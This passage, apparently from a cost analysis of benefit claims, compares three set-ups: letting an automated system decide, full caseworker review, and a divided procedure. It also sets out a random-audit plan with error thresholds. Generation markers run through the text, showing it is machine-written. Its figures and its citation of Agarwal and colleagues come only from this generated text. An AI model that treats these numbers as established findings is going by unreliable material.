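The ranking could easily change. If staff who reviewed everything caught 41% of the mistakes, that procedure would cost about the same as the divided one. The ranking is even more sensitive to how well the search for contrary evidence works. If the search settled only half of the disagreements correctly, the divided procedure would cost €101,180. The search has to settle about 60% correctly for the divided procedure to be cheaper than letting the system decide everything. Nobody has established how well such a search works, so an office should try it on a few hundred claims before adopting it. Agarwal and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because disclosure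 added almost nothing in the cases they left to people. However, their system was close to guessing on those cases, while this one gets about 80% of them right.

**Random audit.** An auditor draws 150 of the 600 automatic payments at random and investigates them fully. The auditor can expect about five to be wrong, which implies 20 among the 600, although chance could put anywhere from two to nine in the sample. Reviewing these payments becomes worthwhile when €20 / (0.6 × €500) = 6.7% of them are wrong, or ten in the sample. If the auditor finds ten or more, the office should send confident payments back to caseworkers. The auditor also draws 100 of the 400 reviewed claims and judges each one before seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's verdict. About 12 of the caseworkers' decisions can be expected to be wrong.

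People appeal against refusals but rarely against payments, so appeals are only a partial check and can't replace the audit. Auditing 250 claims at €40 each costs €10,000, which is more than the divided procedure's advantage over full review if the office using full review does no audit. But the sample needed for a given precision hardly grows with the number of claims, so an office that handles 50,000 claims a year could audit a few hundred in each group for well under €1 per claim handled.
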